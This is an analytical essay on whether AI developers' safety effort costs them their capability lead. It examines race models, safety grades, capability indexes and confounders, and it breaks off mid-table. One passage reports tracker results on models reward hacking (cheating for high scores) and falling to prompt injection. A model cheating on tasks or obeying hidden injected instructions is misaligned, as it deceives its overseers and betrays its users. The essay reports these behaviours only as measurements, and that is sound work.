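# Does safety effort cost AI developers their lead? Confounders and natural experiments

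## What does it mean to say that safety effort costs a developer its lead?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have AI models at or near the highest capability available. They are usually called frontier developers. All of them do some work to keep their models from causing harm. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, train them to refuse harmful requests, study why they misbehave, and occasionally hold back a finished model. A developer's safety effort is the staff, time and compute (computing power for training and running models) that this work uses, plus the sales the company loses by doing it.

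A developer's lead is its position relative to its rivals in model capability, which can differ from its position in revenue. Many people in and around the industry think that safety effort reduces this lead, and a good deal of policy depends on whether they are right. If safety effort slows a developer substantially, a careful company that acts alone will fall behind the leading developers, and only rules that bind everyone can keep standards up. If the effect is small, the risk of being overtaken is a poor reason to cut safety effort.

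### The claim and its opposite

The claim rests on several ways that safety effort could set a developer back. A developer that tests more releases its models later. When a model fails a test, engineers have to find the fault and retrain the model on chips that could have been training its successor. A cautious company may also turn down lucrative contracts, and investors who doubt the value of safety work may put their money elsewhere. Because better models help build the next ones, a small gap then grows. So someone who accepts that the top developers' models are close today can still expect a gap to open.

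*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states flatly that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, is "faster and easier" for those who ignore safety. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the common term "alignment tax" for this cost and points to safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence. The resignations are some evidence that OpenAI put speed first, but they don't show how much speed it gained.

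The most prominent person in the industry to make this claim is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that if developers slowed down together they could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His example from 2026 is the Mythos models, which Anthropic held back from general release for four months, losing, he thinks, "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*.

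Amodei also makes the opposite claim. In what he calls the "Race to the Top," one company shows that responsible practice is possible, and market forces push others to copy it. He says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice at the company, and that other employers became much more interested in a practice once a few candidates had cited it as a reason for turning them down. He adds that customers sometimes have the same effect. If so, safety effort makes up for part of the time and resources it takes, since a company that hires better people should build better models.

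Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has doubts about both halves. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he worries that candidates for jobs at Anthropic may cite safety because they have to fit its culture. He also judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its decisions in ways that are not obvious. If a shortage of compute would have delayed a release anyway, for example, caution did not cause the delay. Safeguards can also put off customers. Amodei has said, as Constantin reported, that rivals sometimes sell against Anthropic by pointing to how strict its biology safeguards are.

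Amodei's two claims are compatible, and the dispute is over the net effect. For example, a developer that loses three months to testing and gains one back through hiring would be two months worse off.

### Three questions and a missing number

People who argue about this tend to run three questions together.

Finding out whether more cautious developers trail requires ranking companies by safety effort and by capability. The rankings may be hard to agree on, but both describe things that exist.

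Safety effort sets a developer back if the developer would have been further ahead without it. A careful company can trail its competitors for unrelated reasons, and a careful company that leads them may still have lost ground because of its caution without anyone noticing.

A developer loses its lead to safety work only if the resulting delay is longer than its margin over competitors. A three-month delay leaves a developer ahead if it had an eight-month lead, but not if it had a two-month lead.

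Answering the last two questions requires knowing the cost of caution, which is how much lead a developer loses because of its safety effort, all else equal. If L(s) is the lead a company would have with safety effort s, the cost of caution is L(less effort) minus L(actual effort). It is negative if safety effort increases the lead on balance. Nobody observes L(less effort), because the company did not choose that level of effort.

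A decision Anthropic made in 2022 shows how much guesswork goes into that first term. The company had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and chose to delay releasing it. "We probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that", Amodei said in an interview that NDTV covered in *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*. He may be right, but his estimate assumes that if Anthropic had released first, it would have had the compute to serve a mass public and would have won that public over. It also depends on how OpenAI would have responded. Anthropic said it waited because a release would start an arms race, so by that reasoning its rivals would have moved faster than they actually did.

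The comparison also needs a stated alternative. Skipping one round of tests and closing the safety team are both "less effort", and there is no reason they should change the developer's lead by the same amount.

### How a comparison goes wrong

The cost of caution is the size of the effect that safety effort has on a developer's lead. A confounder affects both safety effort and lead, and so creates or hides a link between them; compute is an obvious candidate. In reverse causation, a company's position changes how careful it is. A mediator is a step through which safety effort acts on the lead, such as the easier hiring that Amodei describes.

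As an analogy, suppose someone records how much safety gear each hiker carries and who reaches a mountain hut first. Gear is heavy, so it slows any given hiker down. But strong hikers carry more and also walk faster, so the hikers with the heaviest packs may arrive first. Strength is a confounder, and here it hides how much the gear slows hikers. If nervous beginners carry most of the gear, the hikers with heavy packs will arrive far behind, and an observer will attribute the delay to the gear when inexperience caused it. A hiker who is well ahead may also stop to buy a rope because they have time, which is reverse causation. And a good jacket may save an hour of sheltering from the rain, in which case the hour saved is a mediator. To estimate the effect of the gear, the observer should compare hikers of equal strength, but not only those who spent equal time sheltering, because that would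 leave out the time the jacket saved.

For developers, suppose safety effort adds a two-month delay and abundant compute saves five months. If the cautious company has the compute, it comes out three months ahead, and caution appears to speed up development. If the cautious company is short of compute, it comes out seven months behind, and the delay from safety effort looks more than three times its real size. Even if safety effort caused no delay, a cautious company short of compute would still trail by five months. So finding a confounder does not show that safety effort causes little delay, because correcting for the confounder may raise the estimate.

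### What the race models contribute

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity e measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

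Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams therefore settle at a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster, and five teams settle at 0.2.

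The model usefully explains how teams that would all prefer a careful race can end up in a careless one, and which conditions make that worse. But it starts from the premise that caution sets a team back, because its c − s term subtracts caution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, states explicitly that higher safety standards are costly to implement and so slow a developer down.

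In the model, how much safety effort lowers a team's chance of winning depends on μ. If one of two teams takes 0.5 more safety than the other, its chance of winning is ½(1 − 0.5/μ)². That is 12.5 percent when μ = 1 and 45 percent when μ = 10, compared with 50 percent if the teams were equally safe. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, but they plot their results over a range of values and do not estimate it. Safety effort can never help a team at any μ, because the model subtracts it from the team's score. The model therefore cannot be evidence that safety effort hurts a developer's chances, or of how much it does.

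It can, however, show how differences in capability hide the effect of safety effort on a team's score. Suppose two bitter rivals each know only their own capability. In equilibrium, each sets its safety level at half its capability. If their capabilities are 1 and 0.6, their safety levels are 0.5 and 0.3. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so their scores are also 0.5 and 0.3, and the more cautious team wins. An observer who compared the two would conclude that safety effort goes with success, because capability confounds the comparison. A third version, in which every team knows every capability, produces reverse causation, since the leading team's safety level rises in proportion to its margin over the runner-up.

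Later models build in the trade-off in other ways. In *To regulate or not* (2019), participants who follow safety procedures incur a cost and move at speed 1, while those who ignore them move faster than 1. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a development speed between a pause and a flat-out race, so showing restraint means moving more slowly by definition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that a more fragmented industry shifts its resources toward speed. That result is interesting if safety and speed do draw on the same resources, but the paper does not test whether they do.

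The model that comes closest to a figure in months is by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three developers divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers. They race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer takes 18 months if it puts half of its compute into capability research and 22.1 months if it puts in a quarter.

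The 4.1-month delay follows from an assumption that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute behind it. With an exponent of 1 instead of one half, the same formula gives 23.4 months, and with one quarter it gives 20.6. How much the delay hurts a developer's competitive position depends on how strongly the commercial prize favours early arrival. Gan sets this so that racing developers would choose to put half their compute into research, the share the scenario started from. A developer that arrives 4.1 months after two tied rivals then has about a 27 percent chance of the prize instead of 33. Gan describes the figures as a scenario and doesn't claim to have estimated them. Safety effort in the game stays fixed at 5 percent of compute, so the 4.1-month delay comes from doing less capability research, whatever the developer does with the chips it frees.

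*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, considers a developer that takes compute for safety from customers instead of from research. Every capability milestone then arrives on its original date, and customers get less service. The developer may lose revenue, but it keeps its lead in capability. The paper also allows for safety work that advances capability, in which case the effect could be positive or negative. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that whether subsidies for computing make a race safer depends, among other things, on how fast safety improves with safety research compared with what developers gain by cutting performance research.

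The models also differ on how rivals react, which affects the cost of caution because a lead is relative. A company that slows down loses less ground than its own delay suggests if rivals slow down too, and more if they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's prize model, the reaction depends on the size of the winner's prize relative to what every developer keeps regardless of who wins. Rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is relatively large, and speed up if it is relatively small. Gan's baseline is exactly at the boundary between these cases, where rivals do not respond to a small change.

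## Do the more cautious developers trail in 2026?

In mid-2026 they did not. Among nine large AI companies, those with better safety grades also tended to have more capable models.

The grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded each company on 37 indicators, such as its tests for dangerous abilities and its protection of whistleblowers, and the institute averaged their marks on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The grades measure safety effort only indirectly, since the experts judge practices and disclosures, not staff time or lost sales.

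Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, one point equals a little under a month of progress.

All the scores below come from one edition of the index, because Epoch AI's estimates shift when it updates them. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.43 in this edition and 153.99 in Epoch's analysis of whether progress has sped up. That 0.56-point difference is larger than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the table.

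| Company | Safety score | Safety rank | Most capable model | Capability score | Capability rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.07 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | Muse Spark | 154.57 | 4 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | GLM-5.2 | 152.72 | 6 | 1 |
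| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.19 | 5 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.94 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.73 | 7 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.29 | 9 | 0 |

Assuming progress of 14 points a year, Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, trails OpenAI by about a week. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all have failing safety grades. xAI and DeepSeek are ten to eleven months behind OpenAI, and Mistral is almost two years behind.

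Spearman's rank correlation turns this pattern into one number. It uses only the order of the companies, so Mistral's very low capability score can't dominate the result. For each company, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. The squares in the table add up to 6. With n companies, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (9 × 80) = 0.95.

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. The orders here differ only in that three pairs of adjacent developers are swapped: Anthropic and OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba, and xAI and DeepSeek.

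The institute stopped collecting evidence for its grades on 3 June 2026, before Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June and GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Replacing these two with the best models that Anthropic and Z.ai had released by 3 June (Claude Opus 4.8 at 158.27 and GLM-5.1 at 150.67) changes no company's rank. Mistral's model is from May 2025, but a newer one would need to score almost 14 points higher to move Mistral up a place.

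The capability scores are a bigger source of doubt. Epoch gives a range for each one, and the ranges of the six companies from Google DeepMind down to xAI all overlap. If the true order of those six were the exact reverse of their safety order, the correlation would fall to 0.40, which is much weaker but still positive.

A second index gives similar results for the companies that can be checked. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, scored Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.5 at 55, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44. The four companies rank in the same order by safety grade.

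### How much could chance do?

Suppose safety and capability were unrelated, so that every possible capability order of the nine companies was equally likely. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 such orders. To see how unusual the real one is, count those that match the safety order at least as closely, meaning that their squared differences add up to 6 or less:

- 1 order is identical to the safety order (sum 0).
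- 8 orders swap one pair of neighbours (sum 2).
- 21 orders swap two separate pairs (sum 4).
- 34 orders have a sum of 6. In 20 of them three separate pairs swap, and in the other 14 one company moves two places while the two it passes move one place each.

That makes 64 orders, or 1 in 5,670. Chance alone would very rarely produce a match this close.

But the nine companies in this count are not independent pieces of evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain danger levels, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some of them made their commitments depend on what competitors do, so one company's grade partly reflects the behaviour of others. The institute also writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation, so one government's rules help to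 set three of the nine grades.

A rough correction is to treat the four American companies that weakened their pledges as one case and the three Chinese companies as another, with xAI and Mistral on their own. Averaging the scores within each group gives this:

| Group | Average safety score | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 2.07 | 157.98 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | 0.74 | 151.88 |
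| xAI | 0.65 | 148.94 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 135.29 |

The two orders now match perfectly, but four cases can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 24. That is still some evidence of a link, but much weaker evidence than odds of 1 in 5,670 would be. Other groupings would give other figures, and nobody knows how many independent cases the nine companies amount to.

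### Is the link there at other dates?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) graded eight of the nine companies, all but Mistral. The table lists those grades with the best capability score each company had reached by early December 2025, in the same edition of Epoch's index, and shows how both had changed by summer 2026.

| Company | Safety score, December 2025 | Capability score, December 2025 | Change in safety score | Change in capability score |
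|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 149.62 | −0.01 | +11.38 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 150.48 | −0.03 | +10.81 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 153.43 | −0.07 | +1.64 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 147.10 | −0.52 | +1.84 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 140.96 | −0.24 | +11.76 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 133.04 | +0.22 | +21.53 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 146.64 | −0.55 | +3.09 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 144.95 | −0.11 | +8.24 |

In December the squared rank differences sum to 24, which gives a correlation of 1 − 144/504 = 0.71. About 3% of random orderings of eight companies would give a correlation at least this high. The correlation is weaker than in the summer, partly because Z.ai and Meta had slightly better safety grades than DeepSeek and Alibaba but less capable models.

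The other reason is that the top three ranked in the order we would expect if more cautious developers trail. Google DeepMind had the lowest safety grade of the three and the most capable model, while Anthropic had the highest grade and the least capable model, roughly three months behind Google's. This is serious evidence if only the companies at the very top are really racing.

This is weak evidence, though. Three companies would fall into exact reverse order by chance 1 time in 6, and the order depends on which capability index is used. On a version of the Artificial Analysis index from around the same time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. By the summer, the reversal had disappeared from Epoch's index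 too, because Google DeepMind ranked third on both safety and capability.

Comparing each company's changes between the two dates removes the effect of anything about it that stayed the same, such as its home country. The correlation between the change in safety grade and the change in capability is 0.55. It should be negative if safety effort held developers back. Meta improved most on both measures, whereas xAI and DeepSeek lost the most on safety and gained little in capability.

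This result is weaker than the others. About 1 in 12 random orderings would match at least as well, and six months is short enough for release dates to matter. Google DeepMind's gain looks small partly because Gemini 3 Pro had come out only weeks before the December comparison. The Future of Life Institute also cut its panel from eight experts to seven and added two indicators, one on military use, so some grades may have changed even though the company's conduct did not.

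In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first in capability, followed by OpenAI, Meta, xAI (listed as SpaceXAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral ranked lower, and depending on their order, the correlation with the summer safety grades is between 0.73 and 0.83 for the nine graded companies (Moonshot has no grade). It is lower than Epoch's 0.95 mainly because xAI had moved up and Google had moved down.

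The two indexes combine different tests, so this doesn't show a fall over the summer. Even scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on the version used in *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

The less cautious companies may nonetheless be catching up with Google. In November, new models from Alibaba (safety grade D−) and DeepSeek (F) ranked above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one of Artificial Analysis's tests, which covers office-style work. DeepSeek's margin was within the test's stated error, but Alibaba's was well outside it. Most of the link between safety and capability comes from the gap between the three best-graded companies and the rest, so a few more results like this would weaken that link considerably.

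### Revenue in place of capability

A developer might keep up technically and still lose customers to less careful rivals, so it matters whether the link also holds for sales. Total revenue doesn't measure AI sales at four of the nine companies, because Google, Meta and Alibaba earn most of their money from advertising or online shopping, and xAI is part of SpaceX.

That leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose main business is AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have the two best safety grades, and each earns many times as much as any of the other three. The rank correlation between safety grade and revenue is therefore between 0.5 and 1. It is 0.5 if OpenAI earns more than Anthropic and the other three rank by revenue in the reverse of their safety order, and 1 if all five rank in the same order on both. With only five companies, though, the two with the best grades would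 also have the highest revenue 1 time in 10 even if grades and revenue were unrelated.

Revenue rankings cannot show what a careful company gave up. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Anthropic lost that sale because of its safety effort, but it is still one of the top two companies by revenue.

### Why a positive link does not make caution free

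The simple comparison does not support the claim that cautious developers trail. Developers with higher safety grades tended to have more capable models in December 2025, summer 2026 and September 2026, and they also tended to have higher revenue. But the same pattern could appear even if caution set developers back substantially.

The more cautious companies could be ahead even if caution slowed them considerably, because they might otherwise have been even further ahead. If each point of safety grade delayed a developer by three months, or 3.5 points on Epoch's index, Anthropic's grade of 2.66 would have delayed it by eight months. Without that delay, its best model would score about 170 instead of 161. If the scores of all nine companies are adjusted in the same way, the correlation between the new ranking and the safety grades is 0.97, close to the 0.95 in the real data.

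The actual scores are equally consistent with the opposite assumption, that each grade point brought a developer's models forward by three months. Removing that benefit would lower the correlation to 0.73, and the more careful companies would still tend to be the more capable ones. We therefore cannot tell from the 0.95 correlation whether safety effort slowed these companies down or sped them up.

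## How do the choice of companies and the measure of safety shape the comparison?

The correlation of 0.95 between safety grades and capability depends on what the Future of Life Institute counts as safety and which nine companies it grades. Other choices can lower the correlation a great deal, and they change how far caution appears to set developers back.

### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute groups its 37 indicators into six domains. Most of the evidence is public, such as company policies, research papers, news coverage and the safety reports released with new models. The institute also sends each company a 35-question survey. Seven reviewers then grade the companies on the domains they know best, each deciding how much weight to give an indicator. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as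 one with ten.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, access for outside testers | 0.81 |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, response to incidents, military use | 0.89 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published danger thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them | 0.87 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Safety research, monitoring of models used inside the company | 0.84 |
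| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | 0.94 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to chatbots, signed codes of practice, stance on new laws | 0.91 |

The last column compares the companies' grades in each domain with their ranks on Epoch AI's index in summer 2026. Companies with the same grade each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill. The link would still be strong if any one domain counted alone, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best grades in all six.

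Reweighting the domains doesn't help, though, if none of them measures safety effort directly. Safety Frameworks, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing contain 18 of the indicators and make up half of the overall score. A company can do well on most of the 18 by publishing, signing or promising something. For example, it gets credit for signing the EU's code of practice for AI developers and for answering the institute's survey, both of which a small policy team could do in a few weeks. No indicator directly rewards holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

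Even some of the more practical indicators may reflect little lost time. Two companies told the institute that the longest any outside tester had a model before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. Three weeks of progress is about 0.8 points on Epoch's index. OpenAI also said that its outside tests finished only after many of its own teams had begun using the model. Such testing can delay a release without delaying research on the next model.

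The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) have the five highest grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to give credit for. This year was the first in which xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. It is hard to say how much the missing answers contributed, since reviewers also gave xAI a failing grade on Current Harms over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors. The institute writes that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

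One of the institute's main findings is that companies say more about safety than they do, which makes their stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public statements did not match how the company did business or what it did about legislation. Reviewers described Google DeepMind as "largely uncooperative on policy" despite its chief executive's public warnings about AI. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but it enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. This finding is also a reason to doubt the institute's own grades as a measure of effort, because reviewers also grade stated commitments.

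Later events suggest that the problem extends to the safety reports. David Robinson, who led the writing of the reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Mowshowitz reported in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026). OpenAI's documents help give it the second-highest grade, but Robinson thought the culture behind them was inadequate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic works hard on its safety culture and that the difference shows in conversations with its staff. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue culture.

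Reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy, but their evidence ended in June. In December, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global problems, criticised the company for quietly circulating a draft federal AI bill. Under the draft, as Wiblin described it in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the US government could stop a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court, and states could no longer require companies to publish safety plans. Wiblin is an advocate, and Anthropic might defend the bill as a workable compromise, but a reviewer who accepted his account would probably lower Anthropic's grade, which is the highest in the table.

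Noise in the grades makes the delay from safety effort look smaller than it is. For example, if each unit of effort delays a developer by three months, but only half of the variation in grades reflects effort and the rest reflects unrelated differences in how much companies publish, a comparison based on the grades would find a delay of only a month and a half per unit. If richer companies also publish more, because they can afford larger policy teams, the measured delay could disappear or look like an advantage.

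### Staff, spending and compute

Safety effort is hard to measure directly because companies publish very little about it. The institute's survey asked how many technical staff worked on each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from persuading a model to break its rules.

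The broadest estimate comes from a newspaper column, Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which compared the companies' investment in safety roles to a rounding error. The companies had declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the column as published in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. Almost a third of the 373 (119 people) worked at Anthropic.

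Anthropic has the best safety grade, but whether its 119 safety staff show that it also puts in the most effort depends on how large the company is. At 3.4 percent, the average share for the four companies, 119 safety staff would correspond to about 3,500 employees. If Anthropic had fewer employees than that when Glass.ai counted, it devoted a larger share of its workforce to safety than the average, and if it had more, a smaller share. Absolute numbers and shares can therefore rank companies differently, and it isn't obvious which is the better measure. A large company may need a bigger safety team to cover more products, but developing a good method for testing a model takes about as much work however many people the company employs in sales.

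Glass.ai also counted broadly, including people with generic job titles, temporary research fellows and outsiders who report flaws for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. Fortune (2024) used a much narrower category in its coverage of departures from OpenAI, counting only researchers on "AGI safety", who look for ways to prevent a future AGI from causing a catastrophe. Someone who blocks harmful requests to today's chatbot would be on Glass.ai's list but not Fortune's, so a rise or fall between the two counts would not show whether safety staffing had changed.

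Published spending figures are no easier to compare. In its survey answers, OpenAI cited a promise by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, to invest at least $1 billion within a year in health research and making society more resilient to AI. It also cited a $2 million programme of grants for outside research on AI and mental health. The larger sum covers medicine as well as safety and comes from the foundation, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI's own developers gave up for safety.

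Compute would be the most useful measure, since safety research and capability research compete for the same chips. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed compute allocation as one of three things companies should measure for the public, and gave a snapshot from inside Anthropic. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Neither this snapshot nor the share of compute that OpenAI moved to safety work in 2026 can be used to rank companies, because each covers only one. To compare their figures, companies would first have to agree on what counts as safety compute, since a run that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it better at following harmless ones.

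Another option is to ignore effort and test how models behave. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score without doing the task. It cheated 0.8 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time. Google did best on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts. These are different Google models, and Flash is a smaller product line, but the results still show how much a company's rank can depend on the test.

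A ranking of companies by how well their models behave may reflect skill as well as safety effort. A more skilled company may need less work to produce a well-behaved model, and the same skill makes its models more capable. This would strengthen the correlation between safety and capability even if safety effort slowed every company down.

### Work that counts as both safety and capability

Customers want a model that resists prompt injection, because they don't want a stranger's email to take over their AI assistant. A company would do much of the work to prevent this even if it cared only about sales. The same is true of training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. The Future of Life Institute's survey lists this training as an example of product safety, but the training also made chatbots useful enough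 to sell. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed dealing with this overlap by defining safety as what is left after removing everything that also helps a company compete. This definition excludes training a model to follow instructions and any protection that customers will pay for. It would usually include research on controlling much more powerful future systems.

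An invented example shows how much the definition of safety matters. Suppose a developer does three kinds of work. Training its models to follow instructions puts them four months ahead of where they would otherwise be. Defending them against prompt injection wins customers but takes engineers away from research, which delays the models by one month. Testing for dangerous abilities delays them by two months.

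| What counts as safety effort | Cost of caution, in months of capability |
|---|---|
| All three kinds of work | −1 |
| Prompt-injection defences and dangerous-ability tests | 3 |
| Dangerous-ability tests only (Dafoe's definition) | 2 |

The developer does the same thing in every row, but someone using the first definition would report that safety effort makes up for the time it takes, while someone using the second would report a three-month penalty.

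Dafoe's definition suits the policy question best. Competition already gives companies a reason to do safety work that helps them win, so a government deciding whether to impose rules wants to know about the safety work that competition discourages. Dafoe expects companies that stay in an intensifying race to spend more on winning and less on other things, including safety work that doesn't help them win.

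The definition largely guarantees the answer, because if safety effort excludes whatever helps a company compete, the remaining work can hardly help it. Take Amodei's argument about hiring. If research on controlling future AI attracts excellent engineers who then build better models, that research helps Anthropic compete. A strict reading would therefore not count it as safety effort, which would rule out the benefit Amodei describes by definition. A better rule is to exclude work whose direct result is a better or more saleable product, and to keep indirect benefits such as hiring in the estimate. This rule would still be hard to apply from outside, since Anthropic says that safety work is spread across its teams.

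### Which companies are in the comparison

The institute selected companies mainly by capability. It consulted a ranking by Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and checked that each company was still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten.

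The correlation falls as the comparison narrows, from 0.95 for all nine companies to 0.80 for the four most capable and 0.50 for the three most capable. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone it is −1, because Anthropic has the better safety grade and was about a week behind. Two companies can only give 1 or −1, so this last figure means very little, but someone who thinks only those two are in the race would count it as a case of the more cautious developer trailing.

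Adding a company can matter just as much. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by university researchers, scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), IBM got 95 in the 2025 edition, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle and xAI got 14. The AI Safety Index doesn't include IBM. If IBM were added as the tenth company, and came first on safety and last on capability, the correlation between the two would drop from 0.95 to 0.42. IBM probably doesn't belong in the comparison, since it isn't trying to build the most capable model, but the correlation depends on judgements like this one.

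A selection effect can hide how much caution sets developers back, even when the measurements are perfect. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 25 fall into each combination of rich or poor and cautious or bold. Wealth adds 2 to a developer's position and boldness adds 1.

| Developers | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and bold | 25 | 3 |
| Rich and cautious | 25 | 2 |
| Poor and bold | 25 | 1 |
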